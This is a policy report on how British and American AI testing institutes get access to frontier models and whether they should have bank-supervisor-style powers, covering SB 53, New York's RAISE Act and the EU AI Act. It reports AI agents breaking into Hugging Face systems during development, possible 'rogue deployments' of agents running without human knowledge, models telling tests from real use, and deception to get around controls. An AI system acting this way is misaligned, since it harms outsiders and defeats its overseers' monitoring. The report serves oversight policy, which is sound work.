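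The security argument has some force. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a government will want to repair its own systems before more people get access to the model. AISI's testing incident in July, in which agents acted against outsiders, would be another reason for caution, though American developers had similar accidents. But AISI is a small group of government testers in an allied country, and giving it a model is much less risky than launching the model publicly.

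It is also unclear how consistently OpenAI had followed the policy. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release earlier that month. This fits the official's account only if American testers had already finished testing the model, or if OpenAI had not followed the policy.

A request to wait can have the same effect as a refusal when testing windows are short. If a developer allows a week for all government testing and the Americans use all of it, AISI gets the model on launch day. The developer could avoid this by starting the American tests earlier or delaying the launch, but it would have to do so voluntarily, because no law requires the British test.

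This may have happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated them as models that AISI would not get to test, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Neither company answered ITPro's request for confirmation. AISI can test a model as a customer once it is on general sale, so at most it could have lost the time before release and access to special versions that only the developer can supply, such as those with safeguards switched off.

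### The request withdrawn, and what AISI has received since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times.

The British government confirmed the change the next day. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest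 models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

That caution seems right, because the White House made the request without any public procedure and apparently dropped it the same way, so it could repeat the request before the next launch. In September, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argued that a British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal counts against the strongest version of his argument, though it came only a month later.

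The best evidence of access since then is AISI's December evaluation of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards off, which ordinary customers don't get. The publication date does not show whether AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. It is also not established whether Anthropic has since given AISI Mythos 5.1, or any later model before launch. A minister's confidence that access will continue is weaker evidence than a system card that names AISI as a tester and gives the dates.

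### Meta's delay

In June 2026 the New York Times reported that the US administration had been emailing Meta to urge it to submit its most capable models for federal security review. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed the newspaper's finding that Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to this.

Agreement looked close at the time, and the headline of Hale's *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (2026) is a quotation about the talks. But no reliable report has since shown that Meta signed. It is also unclear whether the administration had in mind an agreement with CAISI, like those Meta's rivals had signed, or the scheme in Executive Order 14409, which was then three weeks old. A company could join either without the other.

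Meta signed the White House accord in September, but the accord gives CAISI no right to test a model. Duball describes it as part of a self-regulatory approach.

As far as the public record shows, Meta's delay brought it some bad publicity and a series of emails from officials, but no one fined the company or stopped it from releasing a model. The American scheme was still voluntary for Meta in the summer of 2026, judged by the consequences of refusing.

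### Pressure on the companies that do cooperate

Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government expanded early access to get the June export controls lifted, according to ITPro. The controls rested on a separate legal power and did not require Anthropic to submit models for testing. But the company had lost foreign customers and offered access as part of its effort to get them back, so it would be odd to call the offer freely made.

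The government has also influenced who can use new models after testing. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were deciding which companies could have the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a shift of power from the companies to the government. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not give approvals for AI releases.

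Both accounts could be accurate. Officials might never issue a formal approval but still make clear which customers they would prefer a company to exclude. Executive Order 14409 does not allow its access scheme to be used as a licence, but that may not reassure a company that depends on the government's goodwill over exports.

Lawyers at Ropes & Gray argue that voluntary schemes with broad support tend to become standards of care over time, and that a company that stays out may face informal pressure or damage to its reputation. In a negligence case, a court may apply a standard of care by comparing what a company did with what careful companies in the same business do. Five leading developers now have agreements with CAISI. If a sixth skipped government testing and its model then contributed to a disaster, it would have to justify that decision if it were sued.

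Procurement could have a similar effect. Ropes & Gray point to California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state, which applies only to those vendors but could influence what other customers expect. Federal agencies could likewise decide to buy only models that CAISI has tested, which would make the testing less voluntary. No such condition appears in the public accounts of CAISI's agreements.

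The administration has changed how it describes developers' obligations. Trump said of the September accord that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering making the accord binding. On 9 October the president's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents with their models. No law required them to, but few companies would want to test that by refusing.

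This kind of pressure can quickly get a government a lot, but it is a poor substitute for a legal right because officials get whatever they happen to push for at the time. In 2026 that has mostly been early access to models with strong cyber capabilities. There is no public sign that anyone has pushed for committee minutes or a private talk with a company's risk staff. The pressure is also hard on companies, because a developer that gives in to an email has no decision to appeal, whereas a bank can contest a formal order.

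Britain has much less of this kind of power. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and faced some criticism for a few weeks. The British government could not have threatened Anthropic's exports, and it chose not to criticise the company in public.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the most developed American law on what frontier developers must tell a government. As enacted, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. AISI and CAISI can read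 these documents because they are public.

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. This requirement covers the period of internal use, which the institutes often miss. But the developer writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no express right to demand the full assessment.

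SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is fairly narrow. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if someone is killed or hurt. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

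Nobody is known to have been physically injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report it would depend largely on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and on how much catastrophic risk their conduct revealed. The law's definition of a reportable incident excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out. A bank would struggle to argue that it didn't have to report a comparable failure.

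California can pass incident reports to the federal government, so some could reach CAISI. The sharing provision does not cover the summaries about internal use, and it does not provide for sending anything to a foreign body such as AISI. The public cannot obtain the incident reports under California's public records law.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling California's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. CAISI belongs to a federal agency, so these employees could probably report such a danger to it. But they would have to come forward themselves, because CAISI can't use SB 53 to summon anyone. The protection also may not cover less serious concerns, such as a risk manager's view that the launch should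 wait a month.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the duties to publish and report. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the penalty.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer owes the state a report under it. The legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025, which would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

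The amended law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also places a new AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's state-chartered banks. That could matter in time, because the department has staff who know how to examine a company's records and question its risk managers. But the law's main duties are to publish and to report, and these don't give examiners access to a developer's files. Neither CAISI nor AISI has a right to New York's reports, and CAISI would see them only if the state passed them on.

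Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a single national standard, as Ropes & Gray notes. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a successful lawsuit or an act of Congress could block one.

### The European Union's power to demand and test

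The EU's AI Act goes much further. It places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that could affect the whole European market or spread widely through society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation because of its capabilities. A fixed threshold like California's could miss such a model, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

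Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when it doesn't have enough information to judge compliance or when it is investigating systemic risks. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

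A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act, the Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use them.

This is the closest that any of these laws comes to bank supervision. American examiners inspect banks on a fixed schedule whether or not anything seems wrong, while the AI Office needs one of the grounds in Article 92 before it evaluates a model. Articles 91 and 92 cover requests for information and evaluations of models, but they do not let officials question any officer of the company under oath, as American bank examiners can.

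In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that spells out the Act's general duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Signatories must give the AI Office a "model report" by the time they put a model with systemic risk on the European market. If they have good reason to be late, they can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days. The report must set out the developer's analysis of the risks, why it considers them acceptable, how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

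Neither AISI nor CAISI is publicly known to receive a document like this from any developer. The report covers much of what an internal risk assessment would, and some of what governance records would. But the company writes it for a regulator at the end of the process, so it could present the decision as orderly and omit the earlier disagreement. In the hypothetical case of the chief executive who overruled the risk staff, a truthful model report might mention the weakness in long conversations and the reliance on account monitoring without recording that anyone had advised delay. The AI Office could then use Article 91 to request the memo.

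The Act gives the two institutes little. The Commission must keep confidential information secret. It may share that information with regulators in other countries under suitable confidentiality arrangements, but neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator, so they might not qualify even if their governments made such an arrangement. They can still read any summaries the companies publish.

European law may not have required Anthropic to give the AI Office a model report on Mythos 5.1, because that duty arises when a company puts a model on the European market and Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. A developer can stay outside the law, at least for a while, by giving up European customers. The most dangerous models are also the ones a developer is most likely to limit to a few chosen partners.

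| Law | Recipient | What a developer must provide | Use to AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; incident reports | The state may forward incident reports to the federal government, and so to CAISI; nothing for AISI |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports within 72 hours | No right for either |
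| EU AI Act | The AI Office | Incident reports; documents and access to models on demand | No right for either |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | The AI Office | A full model report by the time of release in the EU | No right for either; published summaries only |

### Proposals in London and Washington

Britain has no comparable law. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. In August, after the testing incidents at AISI and elsewhere, eWeek reported that he still defended the voluntary system but would not rule out a statutory one. In its 2024 manifesto, the governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models.

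His defence of the voluntary system seemed stronger in August than it did a month later. After the Mythos 5.1 report, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

A British statute would have to specify what a developer must submit. eWeek notes that it could cover only the underlying model, or the whole agent with its tools, login details and permission to act on other systems. The choice matters because a model that seems harmless in a chat window may behave differently with access to the internet. If Parliament required only the model, AISI would have to guess how the developer planned to equip it, or rely on the developer to tell it voluntarily.

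A harder problem is that most of the companies are American. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and if a company such as Anthropic were reluctant, it would probably comply to keep its customers. But if the US government used export controls to stop a company from sharing a model with AISI, the company would almost certainly obey the controls and stay out of the British market. British ministers would therefore still need to negotiate with Washington, as Narayan did in the autumn.

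They would also have to consider how Americans would react. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested in September that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it did not regulate online speech as it does. A new British duty on American companies could easily become part of the same dispute, even though testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities has little to do with policing speech.

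Representative Obernolte's bill would make CAISI more stable by establishing it permanently, but access would remain voluntary unless Congress also required developers to provide it and set a penalty for refusing.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. Officials could ask for a system's code, training data and model weights, which is deeper access than either institute is publicly known to have had to a closed model. The bill would bar developers from releasing a system without complying, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for those that did. The access would go to a different department from CAISI's, so CAISI's work might move there unless the two agreed to share it.

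The White House has called for a single national standard, which could reduce what the law requires of developers. If Congress overrode state laws and left testing voluntary, American developers would have fewer legal obligations at home than they do now. If it instead created an equivalent federal duty, CAISI might receive the reports that now go to California's emergency office. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

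## Should AI institutes have the access that bank supervisors have?

No law in force gives AISI or CAISI a right to read a developer's records or question its staff, but researchers have proposed such powers since at least 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested a supervisory authority that could request information, investigate on site and require audits. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) called for investigative powers and for audits of how developers govern themselves. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision may be the form of regulation that best manages the risks while leaving room for innovation.

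These authors have regulators in mind, whereas AISI and CAISI are testing bodies. The argument for giving the two institutes a bank supervisor's access needs five premises:

1. Testing a model cannot show how a company weighs and accepts risk.
2. Published reports and hired auditors do not supply what is missing.
3. AISI or CAISI could use the material well and keep it safe.
4. Legal compulsion would not cost the institutes the candour that now gives them deep technical access.
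5. The reasons for intruding on banks also apply to AI developers.

A weaker conclusion could still hold if one of the premises were false. For example, if the institutes couldn't handle the material, some other public body might still need it.

### What a test of the model leaves out

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's model as on procedural matters, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face. The trouble began during development, so a test of a finished model could not have caught it.

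The timing supports Apollo's point. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but that the company didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. A test could have measured how well those agents hacked, but not how long the company would take to recognise a warning.

The main objection is that people can write records for show. Directors who know that officials will read the minutes may have a lawyer edit them first. A hacking test is harder to fake, because the model either gets into the target system or doesn't. Bank supervisors have met this problem. *Trump 2.0 bank supervision* reports that in January 2025 Travis Hill, then vice-chair of the FDIC, said the reviews of Silicon Valley Bank's failure had revealed an emphasis on process over core financial risks.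 Even Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want AI companies to keep more records, warn that a company could log an objection after the decision, when it could no longer change anything.

But tests can mislead too. The developer chooses which checkpoint to supply, and models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. Examiners can also look beyond polished minutes and ask for emails, chat messages and monitoring logs that staff produced for their own purposes, which are much harder to falsify consistently. The objection therefore doesn't refute the premise, though a right to see only board papers would be much less useful than a right to see everyday records.

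### Evaluators whom the companies invite in

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in September 2026 that however long the company's own reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposed "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) commits Anthropic to this and cites bank supervisors as a precedent.

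Anthropic began giving a team from METR such access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so the company can't simply publish it. Evaluators can read this information and publish their conclusions. If they do this well, governments may have less need to see the material themselves.

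METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that they are taking its conclusions partly on trust.

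OpenAI's version is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside organisations: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests of whether models deceive or manipulate.

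Contact with staff is the weak point. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes those terms and argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Under those terms, a risk manager who had lost an argument about a launch would have little reason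 to speak freely.

Other critics object to the whole arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that bank supervision works because examiners aren't paid by the bank, follow a known series of steps from a question to an order, and have the power to act at the end of it, and that Anthropic's plan lacks all three. They overstate the difference in pay, since American banks fund their examiners through fees. But a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has only about 35 employees and accepts free use of developers' models, though not cash. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, compares the plan to the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and argues that such monitoring doesn't work without government enforcement.

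However, the programmes are only weeks old, and the terms of outside reviews have been improving. METR previously needed companies' approval to publish some of its evaluations. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, the companies could redact their own unpublished information but had no right to approve the report. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Banking also offers a hopeful precedent. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that supervision in New York started as an arrangement among the banks themselves, before statute took over. The banks' clearing house inspected members and expelled those that failed.

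Embedded evaluators may therefore fill much of the gap for the public. They would help the institutes less, because an evaluator who has read a confidential memo may not be free to show it to a government tester. Amodei (2026) also doesn't want the system to depend on goodwill, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

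### Whether the institutes could handle the material

A single bank examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). If CAISI assigned twelve people for twelve weeks to examine each of its five partner companies once a year, the work would take 720 person-weeks, enough for about 16 full-time staff.

Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Paying 16 examiners that much would cost $6.4 million a year, nearly two-thirds of CAISI's $10 million budget but only about 8% of AISI's estimated $80 million. Teams of six working for six weeks would need only a quarter as many people. Money is therefore a minor obstacle for AISI and a serious one for CAISI, though Congress could easily remove it.

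Both institutes would also need to hire people with different skills. An expert in viruses or computer security isn't necessarily good at noticing what meeting minutes leave out. Former bank examiners might be, but they would need help from the technical staff to judge whether a developer's explanation made sense.

Leaks are a reasonable fear. Criminals could learn from a leaked risk assessment which safeguards the developer considers weakest. A leak could also move the share price of a listed company, and Anthropic is preparing to list. Bank law addresses similar dangers by making it a crime for examiners to disclose certain information, and a law giving an AI institute access could do the same. Documents are also easier to protect than a model's weights, because institute staff could read them at the developer's offices and take nothing away. Hurel and colleagues recommend not letting security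 concerns hinder safety-critical evaluations.

A harder problem is that CAISI is also supposed to be industry's main point of contact in the government for commercial AI testing and to help develop best practices, according to NIST. Officials in that role need good relations with companies, which an examiner must be willing to damage. The centre also reports informally to a White House office, which makes this worse because a company could not be confident that a frank document would stay with the people who asked for it. Congress could create a separate examining office with its own confidentiality rules, but the third premise is weak for CAISI as it stands.

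AISI is more likely to use internal company material well, because it has more money and probably more capacity, but it is less likely to get that material because most of the companies are American. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute has argued that Washington could see foreign safety institutes' early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad, The Next Web reported. A request for a company's committee papers would look even more like such an attempt.

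### Candour and compulsion

Developers already give the institutes helpful-only models, frequent meetings and lists of known weaknesses, though no law requires it. If companies received legal demands, they might have their lawyers send only what each demand covers. A legal right to records such as committee minutes could therefore lose the institutes informal help, such as an engineer explaining a fault over the phone.

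METR's *Frontier Risk Report* suggests how much a voluntary arrangement can obtain. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. Any of the four could have left without the public learning of it, until it approved its information for release. Even Meta took part, although by June it had still not agreed to federal security review. Using this access, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), though not highly robust ones.

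METR acknowledged that, in return, it challenged relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It said it made such choices because it needed good working relationships. An evaluator that depends on a company's candour may therefore have to leave things out of its own reports.

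Banking suggests that legal powers and frank conversation can coexist. In a 2024 speech, the head of the OCC said supervisors' roles range from persuasive to coercive and that they have to be good at all of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues reckon that supervisors use their milder powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest, and argue that a warning has little force if nobody expects an order to come after it. Ed Newton-Rex criticised AISI's position for the same weakness.

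Banks, however, have had a long time to get used to supervisors' access, and they can't operate without a licence. AI companies might respond to similar access by writing less down. The European Union's AI Office has not had its powers long enough for anyone to know whether they would.

A carefully written law could limit the loss of candour. It could put the examiners in a different team from the technical testers, so that an engineer's offhand remark didn't automatically become evidence. It could preserve legal privilege, as American law does for banks. Perhaps most importantly, it could stop officials from using a company's disclosures for unrelated purposes. With protections like these, the gain in access would probably outweigh the remaining loss of candour, but no one has tested this on AI companies.

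### Whether AI developers are enough like banks

Banks accept supervision partly in exchange for government licences and deposit insurance, which give the government an obvious reason to read their loss forecasts. AI developers need no comparable licence and have no such insurance, so they could reasonably ask why they should give the state more of their internal documents than other software companies do.

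The usual reply is that a developer can harm people who never chose to deal with it. Hugging Face did not agree to let OpenAI's agents attack its systems. Amodei thinks a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote in September 2026 that this could become possible within 6 to 12 months. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion. Amodei's figure is a forecast by an executive with a policy to promote, but even a small chance of losses on that scale would justify some intrusion.

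Governments also inspect many firms whose losses they do not insure. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives three examples: drug inspectors can enter factories, tax authorities can demand financial records, and competition officials can subpoena commercial information. Public backing is therefore not the only good reason for access to confidential records.

The same paper raises a more difficult objection, which is that governments don't yet know whether or how to regulate modern AI, whereas those regulators know what to ask for because the law already states what firms must do. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. Someone examining an American AI developer would mostly have to judge it against the company's own safety policy, which the company can rewrite, as Anthropic did with its threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

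*From Principles to Rules* suggests how regulation could begin before detailed rules exist. The law would state a broad duty, such as reducing the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level, and a regulator would closely oversee how each company met it. This would leave much to the regulator's judgment. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, acknowledges that supervisors have real power and sometimes limited accountability, but argues that they often use that power effectively.

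Bank supervisors have a mixed recent record. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic were all supervised, yet all three failed in the spring of 2023. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) notes that these were three of the four largest bank failures in American history. In Switzerland, the regulator FINMA had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI institute with the same access could also see a disaster coming and fail to prevent it.

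Aviation offers another model. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that AI models should pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do, and that a government agency should be able to block dangerous ones, according to The Decoder. Such inspections suit a finished product, but regulators still need to know how far they can trust the manufacturer. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which the regulator had let Boeing check for itself before two crashes killed 346 people.

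Bank supervision is therefore a good guide to what officials might need to see inside an AI company, but it is less useful for deciding what they should do next, because no measure of AI risk is as settled as a bank's capital ratio.

### Giving an examiner someone to question

A bank examiner can question risk managers and auditors because banks employ them. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) proposed that AI companies adopt the "three lines" model that banks use, which separates managers, risk staff and internal auditors.

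*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argued for internal auditors because developers did not seem to follow best practices in risk governance. It also warned that auditing adds friction, that it works only if the auditors can recognise a bad practice, and that senior managers can capture them. In late 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found that assurance at AI companies was still largely confined to narrow technical subjects.

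The White House accord's internal teams, outside auditors and board committees would move six companies towards this structure. Supervisory access would also make the structure harder to capture, because an executive who wanted to hide an audit finding would know that an official could ask the auditor about it. The institutes might find few records to read and nobody independent to interview if they got such access before the companies had built these functions.

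### Steps short of full supervisory access

An institute doesn't have to get all of a bank supervisor's access at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older ways of controlling risk, from football referees to bank supervision, and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. The table compares five smaller steps.

| Design | What an institute would gain | What it would still lack | Does it need a new law? |
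|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential sight of the full risk assessment | The company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk | Disagreements that the company leaves out | No |
| A named risk officer who may speak to the institute | An account of who objected, and why | Independent proof of what the officer says | No, though legal protection would help |
| Reviews by appointed experts | Answers to questions that the institute chooses | Continuous knowledge of the company | Only to compel a review |
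| Resident examiners | Early warning, and a sense of how decisions really happen | Any power to act on what they see | To prevent the company from ending the arrangement |
| Federally funded research centres as assessors | Skilled staff, secure facilities and no developer money | Company records and interviews with risk staff | Probably not |

Letting an institute read the risk assessment in confidence would burden a developer the least. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages that the public version left out and a draft of an internal review, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. An institute could ask for the same material, and for the evidence that Anthropic later redacted from METR's assessment of its research. A government biologist could then say whether the company's estimate of the biological risk seemed right. The most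 valuable material would be criticism that the developer's staff wrote for their colleagues.

A named risk officer would add a human account of the decision. The officer would need to be free to call the institute without a colleague listening or a company lawyer approving the conversation afterwards, which is more than OpenAI's pilot offers. The company would still choose and pay the officer, but an agreement could require it to tell the institute whenever it replaced one, so that officials could ask the departing officer why. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest disclosing the names of staff who challenged a decision only to the supervisor, which would protect junior employees. A developer could accept both arrangements in its next agreement with AISI or CAISI. If it refused, ministers would be better able to judge whether they needed a law.

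Appointed experts would help an institute that has few staff, and Britain's "skilled person" reviews of banks are the obvious model. The institute would set the questions, approve the expert and receive the report, and the company would pay. METR's investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 would have been more useful on those terms. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and an institute could have insisted on covering both. Experts may, however, go easy on companies that might hire them later. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reduce this risk by paying evaluators from a common fund, run by an independent body, to which all the developers contribute. They also describe "regulatory markets", a related option listed by a UN scientific panel, in which companies buy oversight from private supervisors that governments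 license.

Resident examiners would see the most. They would be in the building while staff were already using an unreleased model, often long before a testing window opens, and might hear about a problem in casual conversation while it was still only a worry. Michael Bennett argues in an essay on supervision that working on site is only one optional feature, and that broad access to information, continuous attention, and people who know one company well matter more. The comparison with nuclear power stations, where American inspectors work on site, can make physical presence seem like the important part.

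Examiners who know a company well may also want to work there. Karpf points out that people who do similar work to Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to work there. Cooling-off periods help, and both bank supervision and OpenAI's pilot use them. Regularly moving examiners between companies would also help, though they would lose some of the familiarity that makes them useful. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and let a resident team stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a set capability level or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. That power would turn an institute into a regulator, so it needs a separate justification from the case for access.

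The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the Defense Department bring federally funded research and development centres into government testing to add expertise. Outside organisations such as universities run these centres for the government under long-term agreements. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and experience of AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

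The proposal is meant to fix a flaw in Executive Order 14409. The NSA's director helps set the classified standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The research centres would assess the standards, while government agencies would still make the final decisions. The federation admits that another layer of review takes time and money. Time could be the bigger problem, since developers would give the government at most 30 days with a model before their trusted partners receive it.

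The plan covers how the government tests models and does not give anyone a right of access to a developer's risk assessments, committee papers or staff. The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the Defense Department, which has its own interest in using powerful AI. CAISI could still use a similar arrangement for its own reviews. If a developer agreed to let appointed experts read its records, a centre with security-cleared staff and no developer funding would be a strong candidate to do the technical half of the work, alongside former bank examiners.
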